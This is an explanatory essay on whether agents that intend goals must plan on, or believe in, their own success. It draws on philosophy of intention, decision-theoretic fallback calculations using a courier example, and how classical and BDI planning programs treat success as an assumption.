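# Do goal-directed agents plan as if their goals will be achieved?

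## What planning on success means

In philosophy and computer science, an agent is anything that acts to bring something about, such as a person, a firm, a robot or a computer program. Agents with goals make plans, and they often base later plans on earlier ones. Someone who intends to be in Rome in June starts looking for a hotel there, and so seems to assume the trip will happen. Whether an agent must assume it will succeed, and in what sense, is a question for philosophers of intention, decision theorists and designers of planning programs.

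Most of the definitions use a constructed example in which a courier must deliver a parcel in a town by six in the evening. The main road gets her there on time with probability 0.9. The other route crosses an old bridge that is often closed, and gets her there on time with probability 0.6. She picks the road, then books a room in the town that night for 80. If she misses the deadline, she turns back and the room stays empty.

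The courier's *goal* is the state of the world that she acts to bring about, in this case the parcel delivered by six. Her *plan* is an ordered set of actions, sometimes with branches, meant to reach that goal. Her *intention* is her commitment to carry out the plan, which is more than a wish and normally settles what to do. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry notes that "intention" can also mean the purpose behind an act or doing something intentionally, but here it means an intention for the future.) The philosopher Michael Bratman built a theory of intention around this settling role. His *Rational Planning Agency* (2017) adds that prior plans raise the problem of how to carry them out and rule out some of the possible solutions. Once the courier has settled on the town, she needs a bed there and no longer considers supper at home. Her *credence* is her degree of belief, a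 number between 0 and 1, and her credence that she will arrive on time by the road is 0.9. A *fallback* is a part of the plan to use if a step fails, such as a refundable room.

### Four readings of the question

To say that the courier plans as if she will succeed could mean that she believes outright that she will be in the town tonight. This may be true of her and false of a gloomier courier with the same credence. Some philosophers defend a much stronger claim, that no agent can intend to do something without believing that it will do it.

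It could also be about the courier's premises. When she books the room, she reasons from "I will be in the town tonight", whether or not she fully believes it. This is *planning on success*, and *Planning on a Prior Intention* (Alonso, 2020) describes when it occurs. In the paper's example, a man intends to spend the weekend in Chicago and then plans to attend a basketball game there. He can attend only if he gets to Chicago, so in making the second plan he takes the success of the first as given. Choosing a means is different. The courier fills her tank because she intends to drive to the town, but she doesn't need to have arrived there to fill it.

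Alonso argues that anyone who plans as the Chicago traveller does must *rely* on the earlier success, which means treating it as true in reasoning and acting, without having to believe it. A climber can rely on a rope in this sense and plan her whole descent on the premise that it will hold. This requirement applies only to agents who make that kind of plan. The courier could instead make a conditional plan to sleep in the town if they get there and at home if they do not.

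Designers of artificial agents have made a similar distinction between believing and assuming. In the logic of *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020), an agent that intends an action weakly believes in the action's *postconditions*, which is what will be true afterward if the action works. It only assumes the *preconditions*, which must hold for the action to be possible. For example, a household robot in the paper intends to cook dinner, and therefore to buy the ingredients, on the assumption that friends will come tonight, though it doesn't yet know this.

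On another reading, planning on success means accepting only plans that reach the goal if every step works. The courier could accept such a plan while thinking it will probably fail. Pollock's *Planning Agents* describes this as the traditional standard for planning programs, which search until they find a plan that is guaranteed to achieve the goal, given the information supplied. Pollock objects that people do not and could not plan this way. Opening a can, filling a bowl and putting it down usually feeds a cat, but not if the cat is chasing a mouse, comatose or frightened of the dishwasher, and the list of exceptions has no end. People look instead for plans that are likely to succeed. So although certain programs use this standard, it is unlikely to be one that every agent must follow.

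The survey *Planning in BDI agents* (BDI stands for belief, desire and intention) describes a class of programming languages in which an agent runs a ready-made plan and assumes that executing the whole plan achieves the goal. In another class, the agent reasons explicitly about the state of its environment.

Finally, the courier might derive her actions from the assumption that she succeeds. She supposes that she is standing in the town at six, works out which route she most probably took, and takes it. This is *conditioning on success*, which is easily confused with ordinary backward planning. *Goal Regression* describes backward planning as finding an action that would achieve the goal under certain circumstances, making those circumstances a subgoal, and repeating this until the remaining subgoals already hold. Backward planning therefore searches for what would bring the goal about,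 while conditioning on success calculates what is probable given that the goal has come about. Some agents can compute their actions by conditioning on success, but an agent can have a goal without doing so.

### Choosing a plan without assuming success

Decision theory lets the courier choose without making any of these assumptions. She multiplies the value of the goal by the probability that a plan will reach it, subtracts the plan's cost, and takes the plan with the highest result. If an on-time delivery is worth 100 to her, the road scores 90 and the bridge 60 before costs, so she would take the bridge only if it cost over 30 less than the road. Pollock thinks that people weigh plans in roughly this way, discounting the value of the goal by the chance of reaching it.

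She can do this without believing that she will succeed. If the road had a 0.2 chance of success and the bridge 0.1, she would still take the road, expecting to fail. She also doesn't assume that she will arrive, since her calculation includes the outcome in which she turns back, with a weight of 0.1. She can consider plans that might miss the goal even if every step worked, such as giving the parcel to a bus driver who usually remembers to pass it on. If that plan had a 0.95 chance of success and was no worse in other ways, she would prefer it to the road. She starts with each route and calculates the probability that it gets her there, rather than supposing that she has arrived and asking how.

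*General agents contain world models* (2025) defines an optimal agent as one that achieves any of its goals with the maximum probability attainable from where it starts. That maximum may be low, so an agent that reaches a goal only one time in fifty is still optimal if no agent could do better.

In an older model, the agent's beliefs include the possibility of failure. *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions* (1991) describes Phil, a member of the House of Representatives who must decide whether to run for the Senate and whether to commission a poll first. Four possible worlds represent his beliefs, one for each combination of poll result and election result, and he loses the election in two of them. He chooses the intention with the highest expected value. If he chooses to run on that basis, he still thinks the worlds in which he loses are possible.

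In *A Framework for Decision-Theoretic Planning I*, Poole (1996) describes a robot that wants to get into a laboratory but may fall down some stairs on the way. Getting in is worth 1,000 and falling is worth minus 1,000. The direct route is risky and uses 50 units of the robot's resources, while the longer route is safe and uses 70. If the robot gets in whenever it doesn't fall, a one per cent chance of falling lowers the expected value of the direct route by 20, which cancels out the 20 units of resources it saves. A robot that assumed it would arrive safely would overlook this. Poole also lets the robot attempt any action at any time, because it may be confident enough to try one without knowing whether its preconditions hold.

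### Why a limited agent plans on success anyway

The full calculation is difficult because it has to cover so many combinations. The courier's evening depends on whether she arrives, whether the client is in, whether there is a load to take back, and so on. Ten such yes-or-no questions make 1,024 combinations. If she takes her arrival as given, she can ignore half of them. *Reasoning simplifying attitudes* gives a small example, in which someone is calculating with the possible venues of a match. Ruling out Los Angeles spares that person from multiplying 0.04 by 0.1 and adding the result to the rest. Each such saving is trivial, but together they become large over a day of planning. Alonso likewise objects to decision theory as an account of how people plan, because people often lack the time, energy and intellectual resources for the calculations.

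*Belief and cognitive limitations* (2015) argues that appealing to yes-or-no attitudes does not work as a remedy. The courier's case at least raises a puzzle. She should not take her arrival as given when a great deal depends on it, but to know when that is, she seems to need the odds and stakes that the shortcut was meant to spare her. Wimmer (2021) reports an answer from the philosophers Jacob Ross and Mark Schroeder, who hold that a believer is disposed to treat what she believes as true but falls back on her credence when the consequences of a mistake are salient. The courier would then only have to notice large potential losses, rather than do the sum every time. This seems right as far as it goes, though she would still be exposed to large losses that she fails to notice.

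### When a fallback is worth its cost

Suppose that she does notice, and stops to work it out. The hotel offers a refundable room for a surcharge of 15, which it keeps either way. Write *p* for her probability of arriving, *L* for what she loses on an unused room and *c* for the price of the fallback. Without the fallback she loses *L* whenever she fails, so her expected loss is (1 − *p*)*L*. With it she pays *c* for certain and loses nothing more. The fallback is therefore worth its cost only if

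(1 − *p*)*L* > *c*.

If she takes the road, her expected loss on the room is 0.1 × 80 = 8. That is less than the surcharge of 15, so she books the ordinary room and plans on success. If the road is shut and she has to use the bridge, the expected loss is 0.4 × 80 = 32, so she pays the surcharge. She switches when the probability of failure rises above 15/80, a little under 0.19. This assumes a full refund. If the hotel refunded only half the price, the refund would save her 16 on average when she uses the bridge, just 1 more than the surcharge costs.

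Weather forecasters have long known this rule as the cost-loss model. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, derives that someone who can pay a cost C to protect against a loss L should do so when the probability of bad weather exceeds C/L. The ratios he collects from actual decisions are mostly small, such as 0.03 for drying raisins and 0.125 for gritting winter roads, so protection is often worthwhile even against events that will probably not happen. He notes that the simple model requires consequences that can be expressed as numbers and a user who is risk-neutral, meaning concerned only with average expense over the long run. A courier with only 80 left might sensibly be risk-averse and buy the refund at *p* = 0.9.

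The probability in the rule has to cover everything that the later plan depends on. If the room came at the end of a sequence of seven steps, each with an independent 0.9 chance of success, the chance of all seven succeeding would be about 0.48. The expected loss on the room would then be about 42, nearly three times the surcharge. Each step looks safe enough to plan on by itself, but an agent that takes them for granted one at a time can end up relying on an outcome that is less likely than not.

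An agent that relies on replanning does not have to prepare for failure in advance, but it must be able to recover when a plan fails. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) contrasts two ways for a robot to plan when it does not know all the facts. It can work out a complete tree of conditional plans beforehand, or it can make assumptions about the unknown facts, follow a plan based on them until an observation contradicts it, and then replan. In an example from *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026), the short path to a goal takes ten blocks of actions and crosses ice, which gives way half the time at the halfway point. An agent that falls in cannot move again before the episode ends. If the episode lasts 100 blocks, and an agent that never arrives counts as taking all of them, the short path takes 55 blocks on average. A program that predicts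 a single future for each plan and scores it by distance to the goal can still choose the ice, because an agent that has fallen in is closer to the goal than one partway round the detour.

The courier can hedge without changing her estimate of her chances. If the hotel cuts its surcharge for a refundable room from 15 to 5, she pays it, because her expected loss by the road is still 8. Her credence remains 0.9. She can even book when she expects to fail. Suppose that a room is worth 100 to her if she arrives, over and above its price, and that her chance of arriving is only 0.2. At the original surcharge, the refundable room brings her 0.2 × 100 − 15 = 5 on average, which is better than not booking. Alonso similarly argues that a traveller with a credence of 0.2 in getting to Chicago may still plan on the trip if he values the game highly enough. He adds that someone who relies on success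 can also form a backup plan, for instance by buying a refundable ticket.

It is harder to say whether her *belief* stays the same. If believing that she will arrive meant ruling out failure, it would make no sense for her to pay even 5 to insure against it. *Plan B* (2022) concludes that people who strive for difficult goals on unfavourable evidence should be at most agnostic about success, and that whether striving is rational can depend on investing in a plan for failure. *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment* (Ross and Schroeder, 2011) discusses a view on which believing something means having a credence above a threshold that moves with the practical stakes. On that view, the courier could stop believing that she will arrive because the room became more expensive, even if her credence stayed at 0.9.

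## Whether intending to act requires believing you will succeed

Some philosophers would deny that the courier could lose her belief in this way and keep her plan, because they think anyone who intends to do something believes they will do it. Paul Grice defended a version of this view in 1971 and Gilbert Harman another in 1976, and David Velleman and Kieran Setiya developed it later. Marušić and Schwenkler defend the strongest version in *Intending is Believing*. They hold that an intention is a belief about what one will do, held on the basis of practical reasoning, or reasoning about what to do. If the courier predicts from past experience that she will forget her umbrella, she believes this without intending it, because she did not reach the belief by deciding to forget. Philosophers call this family of views cognitivism or doxasticism about intention, though a plainer name is the belief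 view.

Philosophers who think that intending to act requires believing you will do it disagree about where the belief comes from. Grice thought that intending combines willing to act with believing that one will, and that people infer the belief mainly from the willing. Alonso reports Setiya's objection that someone might not draw the inference. On Grice's view, a courier who willed a delivery but never concluded that it would happen would not intend to make it, which seems odd. Velleman avoids this problem by making the belief part of the intention. *Belief and Difficult Action* (Marušić 2012) illustrates Velleman's idea with someone who decides to have an espresso. In deciding, she accepts that she will have one, and because she accepts it, she makes it true.

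### Arguments for the belief view

Perhaps the best argument for the belief view starts from how people know what they are going to do. A woman wondering whether she will go to the park this afternoon asks herself whether she wants to go and whether she has promised to be somewhere else. Once she has decided, she can say where she will be. A detective would look at her habits instead, and might notice that she goes every Wednesday, but it would be absurd for her to settle the question that way. Marušić takes this contrast from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. The belief view explains it by holding that when the woman decides what to do, she also forms a belief about what will happen.

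The philosopher Sarah Paul argues instead that people infer what they will do from what they intend to do. On her account, the woman knows she will go to the park because she knows that she has decided to go and that she generally does what she decides. Marušić also gives a reason to think that this special knowledge has limits, by comparing it with a long calculation. Somebody who has calculated correctly still stops knowing the answer if she learns that an equally good mathematician got a different one. In the same way, a person who decides to do something hard, despite evidence that people like her usually fail, does not know that she will do it. So the argument works for easy actions like going to the park but does not settle the hard cases.

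The belief view can also explain why intentions must be consistent. The courier cannot sensibly intend to be both in the town and at home at six. If intending to do something involves believing that you will do it, she would believe two things that cannot both be true. Velleman challenges those who think intention doesn't require this belief to explain why intentions must still be consistent. Suppose a traveller plans to fly to Chicago tonight but doubts that he will get there. If he can have this plan without believing that he will carry it out, why shouldn't he also plan to have dinner in New York, to improve his chances of doing at least one thing he intends?

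Bratman answers that people need their plans to coordinate what they do. Someone with two incompatible plans will work against himself, whatever he believes about his chances of success. He might, for example, pay for a flight and then invite a friend to dinner in the city he is leaving. This seems enough to explain the traveller's mistake. It also leaves him free to plan a dinner in New York in case the flight is cancelled, which is sensible.

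Another argument comes from the way people talk. They usually express an intention by saying "I will", and "I will be there, but I probably won't" is close to nonsense. A man who says he has no worries about retirement because he plans to win the lottery is making a joke. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* uses this joke to explain Harman's idea that people who intend to do something think, roughly, that they are going to do it. But other views can explain the joke too, since the man cannot make himself win and presumably expects to lose. Donald Davidson accepted that someone who sincerely says "I will do it" must, under certain conditions, believe it, but he suggested that this is because of the saying, not the intention. "I intend to be there, but I may not make it" is an ordinary sentence. Marušić replies that "I intend" expresses less than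 a full intention here, just as "I believe" can express less than full belief. He may be right, but nothing in the sentence itself supports this reading.

*Why cognitivism?* examines the arguments from speech, planning and self-knowledge and finds none of them compelling. In *Strong cognitivist weaknesses*, Hauthaler (2023) argues that Marušić and Schwenkler cannot account for various features of intention and of how people express it. In all these arguments for the belief view, the reason for positing the belief is that it would explain something else. They are therefore vulnerable to rival explanations and to any clear case of someone who intends to act without believing they will succeed.

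### Intending without believing

Davidson describes a man who writes with carbon paper between his sheets, pressing hard to make ten legible copies at once. He is not at all confident that the tenth will come out. If it does, he will have made ten copies intentionally, so he seems to have intended to make ten without ever believing he would.

Andreou (2004), in *Instrumentally Rational Myopic Planning*, quotes two more examples from Bratman. In one, a man intends to carry out a rescue but seriously doubts that he will succeed, because it requires a series of difficult steps. In the other, he intends to stop at a bookshop on the way home, which he could easily do, but knows he is absent-minded and may well forget. He doubts his ability to do what he intends in the first case, but only his memory in the second.

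Andreou adds that people often form intentions without making any prediction. She describes an agent who forms beliefs sparingly and predicts her own future choices only when something depends on them. Before putting money into a bond fund with a stiff penalty for early withdrawal, this agent asks whether she is likely to want it back within six months. If she could withdraw it freely, she would not ask. Someone might likewise intend to finish a paper tomorrow without thinking about tomorrow, even though a moment's reflection would have reminded her that urgent chores will take up the day. She isn't mistaken about how much time she will have, because she hasn't considered it. It is hard to see what, apart from the belief view itself, would show that her intention came with some belief anyway, though a defender of that view could insist that it did.

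Bratman calls the conclusion he draws from his cases the asymmetry thesis. Other things being equal, it is irrational to intend to do something while believing that you will not do it. But it need not be irrational to intend to do something without believing that you will do it. This second half covers people who are agnostic, believing neither that they will succeed nor that they will fail. It does not imply that their intentions are always rational. An agnostic rescuer might be foolish to set out, perhaps because somebody better qualified is on the way, but merely lacking the belief that he will succeed does not make him irrational. Logicians have since built both halves of the thesis into formal models of artificial agents.

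The case of someone who thinks she will *probably* fail is less clear. Marušić holds that it is irrational to intend something outright while believing that one is likely not to do it. Andreou grants only that nobody can form an intention to do what she is sure she will not do. Davidson requires only that the agent's credence in success be greater than zero.

The courier who takes the road with only a 0.2 chance of success, expecting to fail, is a disputed case. If "expecting to fail" means she has concluded that she will not arrive, then on Bratman's thesis it would ordinarily be irrational for her to intend to deliver the parcel on time, though she could still intend to see how far she gets. If it means only that she has a credence of 0.8 in failure and regards the question as open, the thesis does not imply that her intention is irrational.

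### Replies to the counterexamples

A common reply is that the copier intends only to *try* to make ten copies. He believes he will try, so his intention and belief match. Archer, in *Trying Cognitivism*, defends this reply against John Brunero, who objects that it prevents the belief view from explaining what it was supposed to explain. For example, the courier turns down a job at the other end of the county at half past five because she intends to deliver the parcel by six. If she intended only to try, and setting off counted as trying, she could set off and then take the other job.

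Marušić raises a dilemma for the reply. Suppose a smoker decides to try to quit. If this decision leaves him free to light a cigarette whenever he really wants one, he can be confident of carrying it out, but he has decided almost nothing. If it commits him to refusing cigarettes even when he badly wants them, trying is about as hard as quitting, and he has the same reasons to doubt that he will do it.

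The copier avoids this dilemma better than the smoker, because he can press as hard as possible and be sure that he is doing so. But the reply leaves out that he would switch to a slower, lighter stroke if he learned that it made better copies, which he would have no reason to do if he intended only to press hard.

Other philosophers require a weaker belief. Robert Audi holds that someone who intends to act must believe either that she will do it or that she is more likely than not to do it. The courier on the bridge, with her 0.6 chance, meets this condition, but a rescuer who thinks the odds are against him does not. With the weaker condition, however, part of the argument from consistency no longer works. Suppose the courier has time for only two of three errands and will pick at random which one to drop. She has a two-thirds chance of doing each errand, so she can consistently believe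 of each that she will probably do it. Yet she cannot sensibly intend to do all three, and the weaker belief does not explain why.

An example from Marušić also weakens the argument from speech. He imagines that a friend's train has a 0.66 chance of being on time. Someone with that credence could not sincerely say that the friend will be on time. If she could intend to do something while equally unsure that she would do it, her intention would not be enough for her to sincerely say "I will".

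Richard Holton uses degrees differently in his idea of a *partial intention*. According to the definition Marušić quotes, an intention is partial if the person also has one or more alternative intentions meant to achieve the same end as it. A courier who carries one copy of a document herself and sends another with the bus driver has two partial intentions. Holton does not hold the belief view, but Marušić points out that the idea of partial intentions could help those who do. They could say that the doubters in the counterexamples have only partial intentions, which do not require belief.

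But this does not fit the rescuer. If he has only one plan, his intention is full by Holton's definition, however much he doubts that the plan will work. Marušić thinks the definition should not require alternatives, since a thing can be unfinished even if its missing parts do not exist. But if doubt alone made an intention partial, the belief view would be true by definition and would explain nothing about the rescuer.

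Marušić's own solution allows an agent to believe, against the evidence, that he will succeed. His example is a smoker who decides to quit, throws away his cigarettes and moves his restaurant booking to the non-smoking section. The smoker has read in a medical journal that most ex-smokers try several times, often as many as eight to ten, before they stop for good. Marušić grants for the sake of argument that the smoker could decide to quit without believing that he will, but thinks that such a decision would not be serious. He concludes that if it is rational for the smoker to decide to quit, the smoker should believe that he will, even though the evidence is against it. The smoker may believe this because quitting is up to him, which for Marušić means that he can fail only by ceasing to try.

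This is plausible for smoking, but not for the carbon copies, which may fail to come out however hard the man keeps trying. Marušić accepts the consequence and says the man cannot seriously decide to make ten copies in one attempt. The same would be true of the courier, since a closed road could stop her, and of most people whose plans depend on things outside their control.

He does soften the condition by letting people treat some possibilities as irrelevant. At a wedding, everyone understands that the couple are leaving aside the possibility that one will abandon the other, so each can still decide to stay for life. The courier could leave aside the closed road in the same way. But leaving a possibility aside while deciding is different from believing that it won't happen, and much closer to what Bratman thinks people do when they plan under uncertainty.

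Rae Langton objects that Velleman's self-fulfilling beliefs are a kind of faith, because they are formed without evidence. Before the woman decides to have an espresso, she has no evidence that she will have one, so she has to form the belief first and get the evidence afterwards. Velleman can reply that she gets the evidence when she decides, since having made up her mind is a good sign that she will go to the machine, and this seems a fair answer in a case like hers.

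This answer works poorly for the rescuer, because the operation is as difficult after he decides as it was before. Setiya concedes something similar when he writes that, because he does not yet know how to tango, he cannot decide to dance it at his wedding without "an unjustified leap of faith". He thinks he should decide to learn the tango and then predict that he will dance it. Marušić doubts that this helps, since the evidence that learning is difficult counts against the prediction as much as against the decision.

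### Planning on an uncertain intention

Velleman also argues from what intentions are for. People plan around their own intentions and those of others. The client stays home until six because the courier intends to come, and the courier books a room because she intends to be in the town. Velleman imagines being agnostic about whether he will be in Chicago, and asks, "why should anyone plan or act on the assumption of my being there?" Alonso tests several answers before proposing his own.

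Alfred Mele argues that intentions can coordinate what people do even if those people don't believe they will succeed. In his example, the Pistons are four points behind in a basketball game with three seconds left, and their player Dumars has just won a foul shot. The team has a plan for this situation, but the players think it will probably fail after the first shot. Dumars can still intend to play his part. On his way to the line, he can even form another intention, to explain the strategy in an interview after the game.

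Alonso replies that Dumars can give the interview whether or not the strategy works. By contrast, the traveller who plans to see a game in Chicago can see it only if he gets there. Alonso also thinks that teammates normally play their parts assuming that the others will play theirs, and that Mele does not explain how Dumars's intention helps them coordinate despite his doubts. The point about the interview seems right. Mele's example shows that an intention can lead to further intentions even when the agent doubts it will succeed, but not that anyone can make plans that depend on its success without assuming that success.

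Brunero proposes that people can plan in light of the *probability* that they will succeed. One of his examples is a player who sees a teammate about to shoot and gets into position for the rebound. Alonso answers that this player is, if anything, planning on the shot missing. He also asks what premise such a planner reasons from. If it is "the probability that I will be in Chicago is 0.7", Alonso objects, Brunero has not explained how the planner reasons from that to buying a ticket for the game.

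This is slightly unfair to Brunero, because people do reason from probabilities. The courier does so when she compares the expected loss on her room with the price of a refund. But her later planning supports Alonso. Once she has booked, she looks for a restaurant near the hotel and agrees to collect a parcel in the town in the morning, both on the premise that she will be there. She uses the probability to decide whether to plan on success, then leaves it out of the plans that follow.

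Alonso finds a similar gap in Davidson's condition that credence must be above zero. Alonso argues that if a traveller with a low credence in reaching Chicago plans on the trip because he values the game so highly, his credences and values have led him to adopt some all-or-nothing attitude toward being there. A defender of this account still has to identify that attitude.

Bratman's original answer was that the attitude is ordinarily a belief, though not part of the intention itself. Intentions control what people do, tend to persist, and shape their later reasoning. Someone who knows this about her intention can infer that she will carry it out, and then plan on the basis of that belief. If she is agnostic about whether she will carry it out, she can make conditional plans. In Bratman's example, a man who is unsure whether he can move a fallen tree from his driveway plans to go to work if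 he moves it and to have the tree company move it if he doesn't.

Alonso finds two gaps in this answer. First, people who are agnostic about whether they will succeed sometimes plan on success outright, as when a traveller hears that airline workers may strike and still buys a ticket for the game in Chicago. Second, even a confident person may never draw the inference, an objection Setiya raised against Grice. She would then be planning on a premise she had not yet adopted.

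In later work, which Marušić quotes, Bratman distinguished belief from another attitude, *acceptance in a context*. A belief aims at the truth, is not normally under a person's direct control, and stays the same from one context to another. Acceptance can vary with the context, depend on practical considerations as well as evidence, and be a matter of choice. A person can take for granted something she does not believe, or set aside something she does. When choosing a restaurant, the courier might accept that she will arrive, but stop accepting it when someone invites her to bet her van on it.

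Marušić objects that acceptance is not enough for a serious decision or a sincere promise. Suppose you are giving a dinner party and think your friend Caitlin probably won't come. For planning purposes you accept that she will be there, so you lay a place for her and cook enough food. You still could not sincerely promise your son, who adores her, that she will come. Marušić adds that decisions have to last from one context to the next, whereas acceptance may not last.

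Both points are correct, but they concern what it takes to decide or to promise. Velleman asked how anyone could plan on something she is agnostic about, but when you lay a place for a guest who will probably not come, you plan on something you think is unlikely. Bratman can use the intention to explain the lasting commitment, and the acceptance to explain the planning.

Acceptance also helps with the other half of Velleman's question, about why other people should plan on an uncertain intention. *A Conditional Intent to Perform* (Klass, 2009) applies Bratman's theory to contracts. In one example, Jones, a coffee-shop owner, contracts to buy the building next door in six months but intends to go through with it only if she gets a construction loan. She treats the loan as an open question, so she plans for the possibility of not buying and has less reason to start preparing. If she took the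 loan for granted, she would be more likely to prepare, and so more likely to perform. The seller could also infer that she considered the risk of not getting the loan too small to plan for.

Klass uses this to explain an Alabama case. A landlord had said she meant to buy the lot next door so that her tenant would have somewhere to park. A jury found fraud, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the verdict in 1997, on evidence that she had never intended to buy the lot unless she found a tenant for a new building on it. She concealed that she was treating the purchase as an open question. On this account, others learn from an agent's intention both what she takes for granted and how likely she is to act, and they can learn this without knowing whether she believes outright that she will succeed.

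Alonso proposes that the attitude is reliance, which differs from belief mainly in what makes it correct. A belief is correct if it is true, whereas reliance is correct if it guides a person's reasoning in a way that serves her ends. A mathematician who wants to refute a claim may correctly rely on it throughout a proof while thinking it false, because her purpose is to derive a contradiction from it.

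Being wrong matters more in planning, since the traveller will not see the game unless he gets to Chicago. Alonso therefore adds a condition about evidence. The traveller may rely on arriving only if he has an end that this would serve, has good reason to think it would do so, and lacks sufficient evidence that he will not arrive. He does not need sufficient evidence that he will. So he may plan on the trip after hearing that there might be a strike, but might not be justified in doing so if he had overwhelming evidence that a strike would last all weekend.

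The proposal addresses both gaps that Alonso found in Bratman's original answer. People who are agnostic about whether they will succeed can choose to rely on success, and nobody has to infer anything first, because planning on success is already relying on it. The second point is convincing, but partly because of how Alonso defines his terms. If relying on something means being disposed to reason from it as a premise, then anyone who plans on success relies on it.

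Alonso also claims that when a confident traveller starts to plan on his belief, the belief "gives way" to reliance, but his example doesn't show this. A traveller who believes he will be in Chicago, and buys a ticket for the game on that basis, would presumably still say he believes it. Alonso could make the weaker claim that the traveller still believes he will be in Chicago and now also relies on it, which would answer Velleman just as well.

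Alonso has come to think that a credence above zero might be enough to meet his evidence condition on reliance. If that were the only condition, it would allow the man to plan to retire on his lottery winnings. But he would still have no good reason to think that relying on a win would serve his ends, since he would probably end up with no savings. On this account, his plan is flawed because relying on a win would be ruinous, not because he doesn't believe he will win.

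Velleman's question about other people has a similar answer. The client can wait at home for the courier if she is likely enough to come, given what he would lose by waiting in vain. Her opinion of her chances is part of his evidence, but he may have better evidence. If he knows she has been on time for nine deliveries out of ten, he can reasonably plan on her coming even if she is pessimistic. It would be less reasonable for him to plan on a boastful courier who is usually late.

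### The argument from backup plans

Sarah Paul argues from the opposite direction, starting with how people prepare for possible failure. She describes Sonia, a partly fictional version of US Supreme Court justice Sonia Sotomayor. As a teenager in the Bronx, Sonia sets out to become a lawyer and then a federal judge, though she doubts her ability and knows that very few Latina women hold such positions. If she nevertheless came to believe that she would not fail, she should treat futures without a judgeship as largely irrelevant to her further plans. It would make no sense for her to save for retirement, since she would have a judge's pension, or to pay to freeze her eggs in case her career fell through and she wanted to have children instead. Yet it can be rational to spend a good deal on such preparations. Paul concludes that someone in Sonia's position should be agnostic about success.

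Paul allows that Sonia could admit she is fallible and take some cheap precautions. Her argument concerns expensive preparations for failure, which Sonia would have to regard as wasted if she were confident of success. Paul adds that a rule against such preparations would most harm people with the fewest resources, since a failed company might be catastrophic for Sonia, while a billionaire's child can recover from several.

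Sonia intends to become a judge. If she keeps this aim, she must register for the law school admission test and give up other projects that would make a legal career impossible. Paul argues that an intention to try would not explain these requirements. Someone who intended only to try could apply to law school as a gamble while also working her way into a crime syndicate, and wait to see which worked out. Sonia can't do this, because she is committed to the career itself and not just to some steps toward it.

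Sonia's main plan also differs from Bratman's plans for the fallen tree, which are merely conditional. If she planned to have a legal career *if all goes well* and to raise children *if it doesn't*, the two plans would have equal standing, and she would only have to keep both possibilities open. Instead, she works to make the career happen, and so to make her backup plan unnecessary. Paul thinks this also affects what Sonia may ask of other people. It might be appropriate to ask her parents to set aside money for law school before she has a place, but less appropriate to ask them for an equal sacrifice, such as moving house, in case her career fails and she needs a babysitter.

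A defender of the belief view could reply that Sonia only aspires to become a judge and does not *intend* to. Paul leaves open whether Sonia's attitude counts as an intention, so Paul's argument does not strictly refute the claim that intending requires belief. But it does make the claim less useful, because Sonia has to take the necessary means and avoid conflicting projects, just as people with intentions do. If these requirements apply to her without the belief, the belief cannot be what generally explains them, and explaining them was one of the main reasons for accepting the belief view.

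The argument also assumes, as Paul says explicitly, that people should plan only on their beliefs. The courier's decision to pay 5 for a refundable room casts some doubt on this. Many people would say that she believes she will arrive and is just being careful, much as homeowners who believe their house will not burn down this year still insure it. Paul replies that anyone who lets people plan sometimes on their beliefs and sometimes on their credences must explain when they should use each. Ross and Schroeder begin to explain this by suggesting that a believer falls back on her credence when a mistake would be serious.

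If they are right, Sonia could believe that she will become a judge and still freeze her eggs, so Paul's argument does not work against every account of belief. It does work against the kind Velleman needs, which settles what will happen and so gives people something to plan on. A defender of the belief view could adopt a weaker kind that leaves room for insurance. But then Sonia could not decide when to plan on success just by believing in it. She would have to consider her chances and what she stands to lose, as an agnostic planner does.

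## How planning programs use success as an assumption

The designer of a planning program has to decide what the program stores, what it computes from that, and what it deletes when something goes wrong, but can leave open what belief is. The simplest planners predict what the world will be like after each step by assuming that the step succeeded.

### Classical plans and causal links

A *classical planner* describes the world as a *state*, a list of the facts that hold at one moment. Each action has preconditions and postconditions, and the postconditions can remove facts as well as add them. The courier's delivery needs three actions.

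| Action | Preconditions | Postconditions |
|---|---|---|
| Load | Van at depot, parcel at depot | Parcel in van, no longer on the shelf |
| Drive | Van at depot, fuel in tank | Van in town, no longer at depot |
| Hand over | Van in town, parcel in van | Parcel delivered |

At the start, the van and the parcel are at the depot and there is fuel in the tank. The planner searches for a sequence of actions in which each action's preconditions hold when it is taken and the goal holds at the end. Loading the parcel, driving and then handing it over meets these conditions, but driving before loading would leave the parcel at the depot.

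Before the van moves, the planner applies the postconditions of loading and then those of driving to the starting state, and checks that the courier can hand over the parcel in the resulting state. It cannot represent a courier who sets off and doesn't arrive. Its rule for computing the next state assumes that she arrives, so the planner never infers this from evidence about roads.

Many planners also record why each step is in the plan. A *causal link* is a record that one step supplies a fact that a later step needs. Loading supplies "parcel in van", and handing over needs it, so a link joins the two. If the courier also has to empty the van for cleaning, doing so between loading and handing over would break the link, so the planner puts the cleaning before loading or after handing over.

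Causal links make it easy to see where one plan depends on the success of another. A link runs from driving to sleeping at the hotel, because sleeping there depends on the drive succeeding. Another link runs from filling the tank to driving, because filling the tank is a means to the drive.

Links are also useful during the journey for checking whether the rest of the plan will still work. If the fuel runs out just as she parks at the client's door, the plan still works, because no remaining step needs fuel. If the parcel falls out on the way, the plan no longer works, because the last step needs the parcel. Shakey, a mobile robot that researchers in California built around 1970, made this kind of check using tables of the conditions its steps needed. But a causal link doesn't include a probability, so the link from loading to handing over is the same whether parcels stay in the van 99 times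 out of 100 or half the time.

### Realism about goals

An agent that takes on new goals needs some rule to keep it from adopting hopeless ones. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, call their rule *strong realism*. They represent each world the agent believes possible as a tree whose branches are the agent's choices. Pruning branches from these trees produces goal trees, and pruning further produces intention trees. Strong realism requires every tree that the agent believes possible to contain a goal tree, and every goal tree to contain an intention tree.

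Phil, the politician who was deciding whether to run for the Senate, believes that he could also retire, but he doesn't seriously consider it. *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions* therefore keeps retirement in his belief trees and cuts it from his goal trees. Pruning removes options that he rejects, but the trees in which he runs and loses stay among his goals because the voters decide whether he wins. Those trees have a value of 100, compared with 200 for keeping his House seat and 300 for winning a Senate seat.

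Strong realism is therefore much weaker than its name suggests. An agent with the goal of keeping open some path to a result must believe that such a path exists, but Rao and Georgeff point out that it need not believe it will ever reach the result. The philosophical view that intending requires believing you will succeed is far more demanding.

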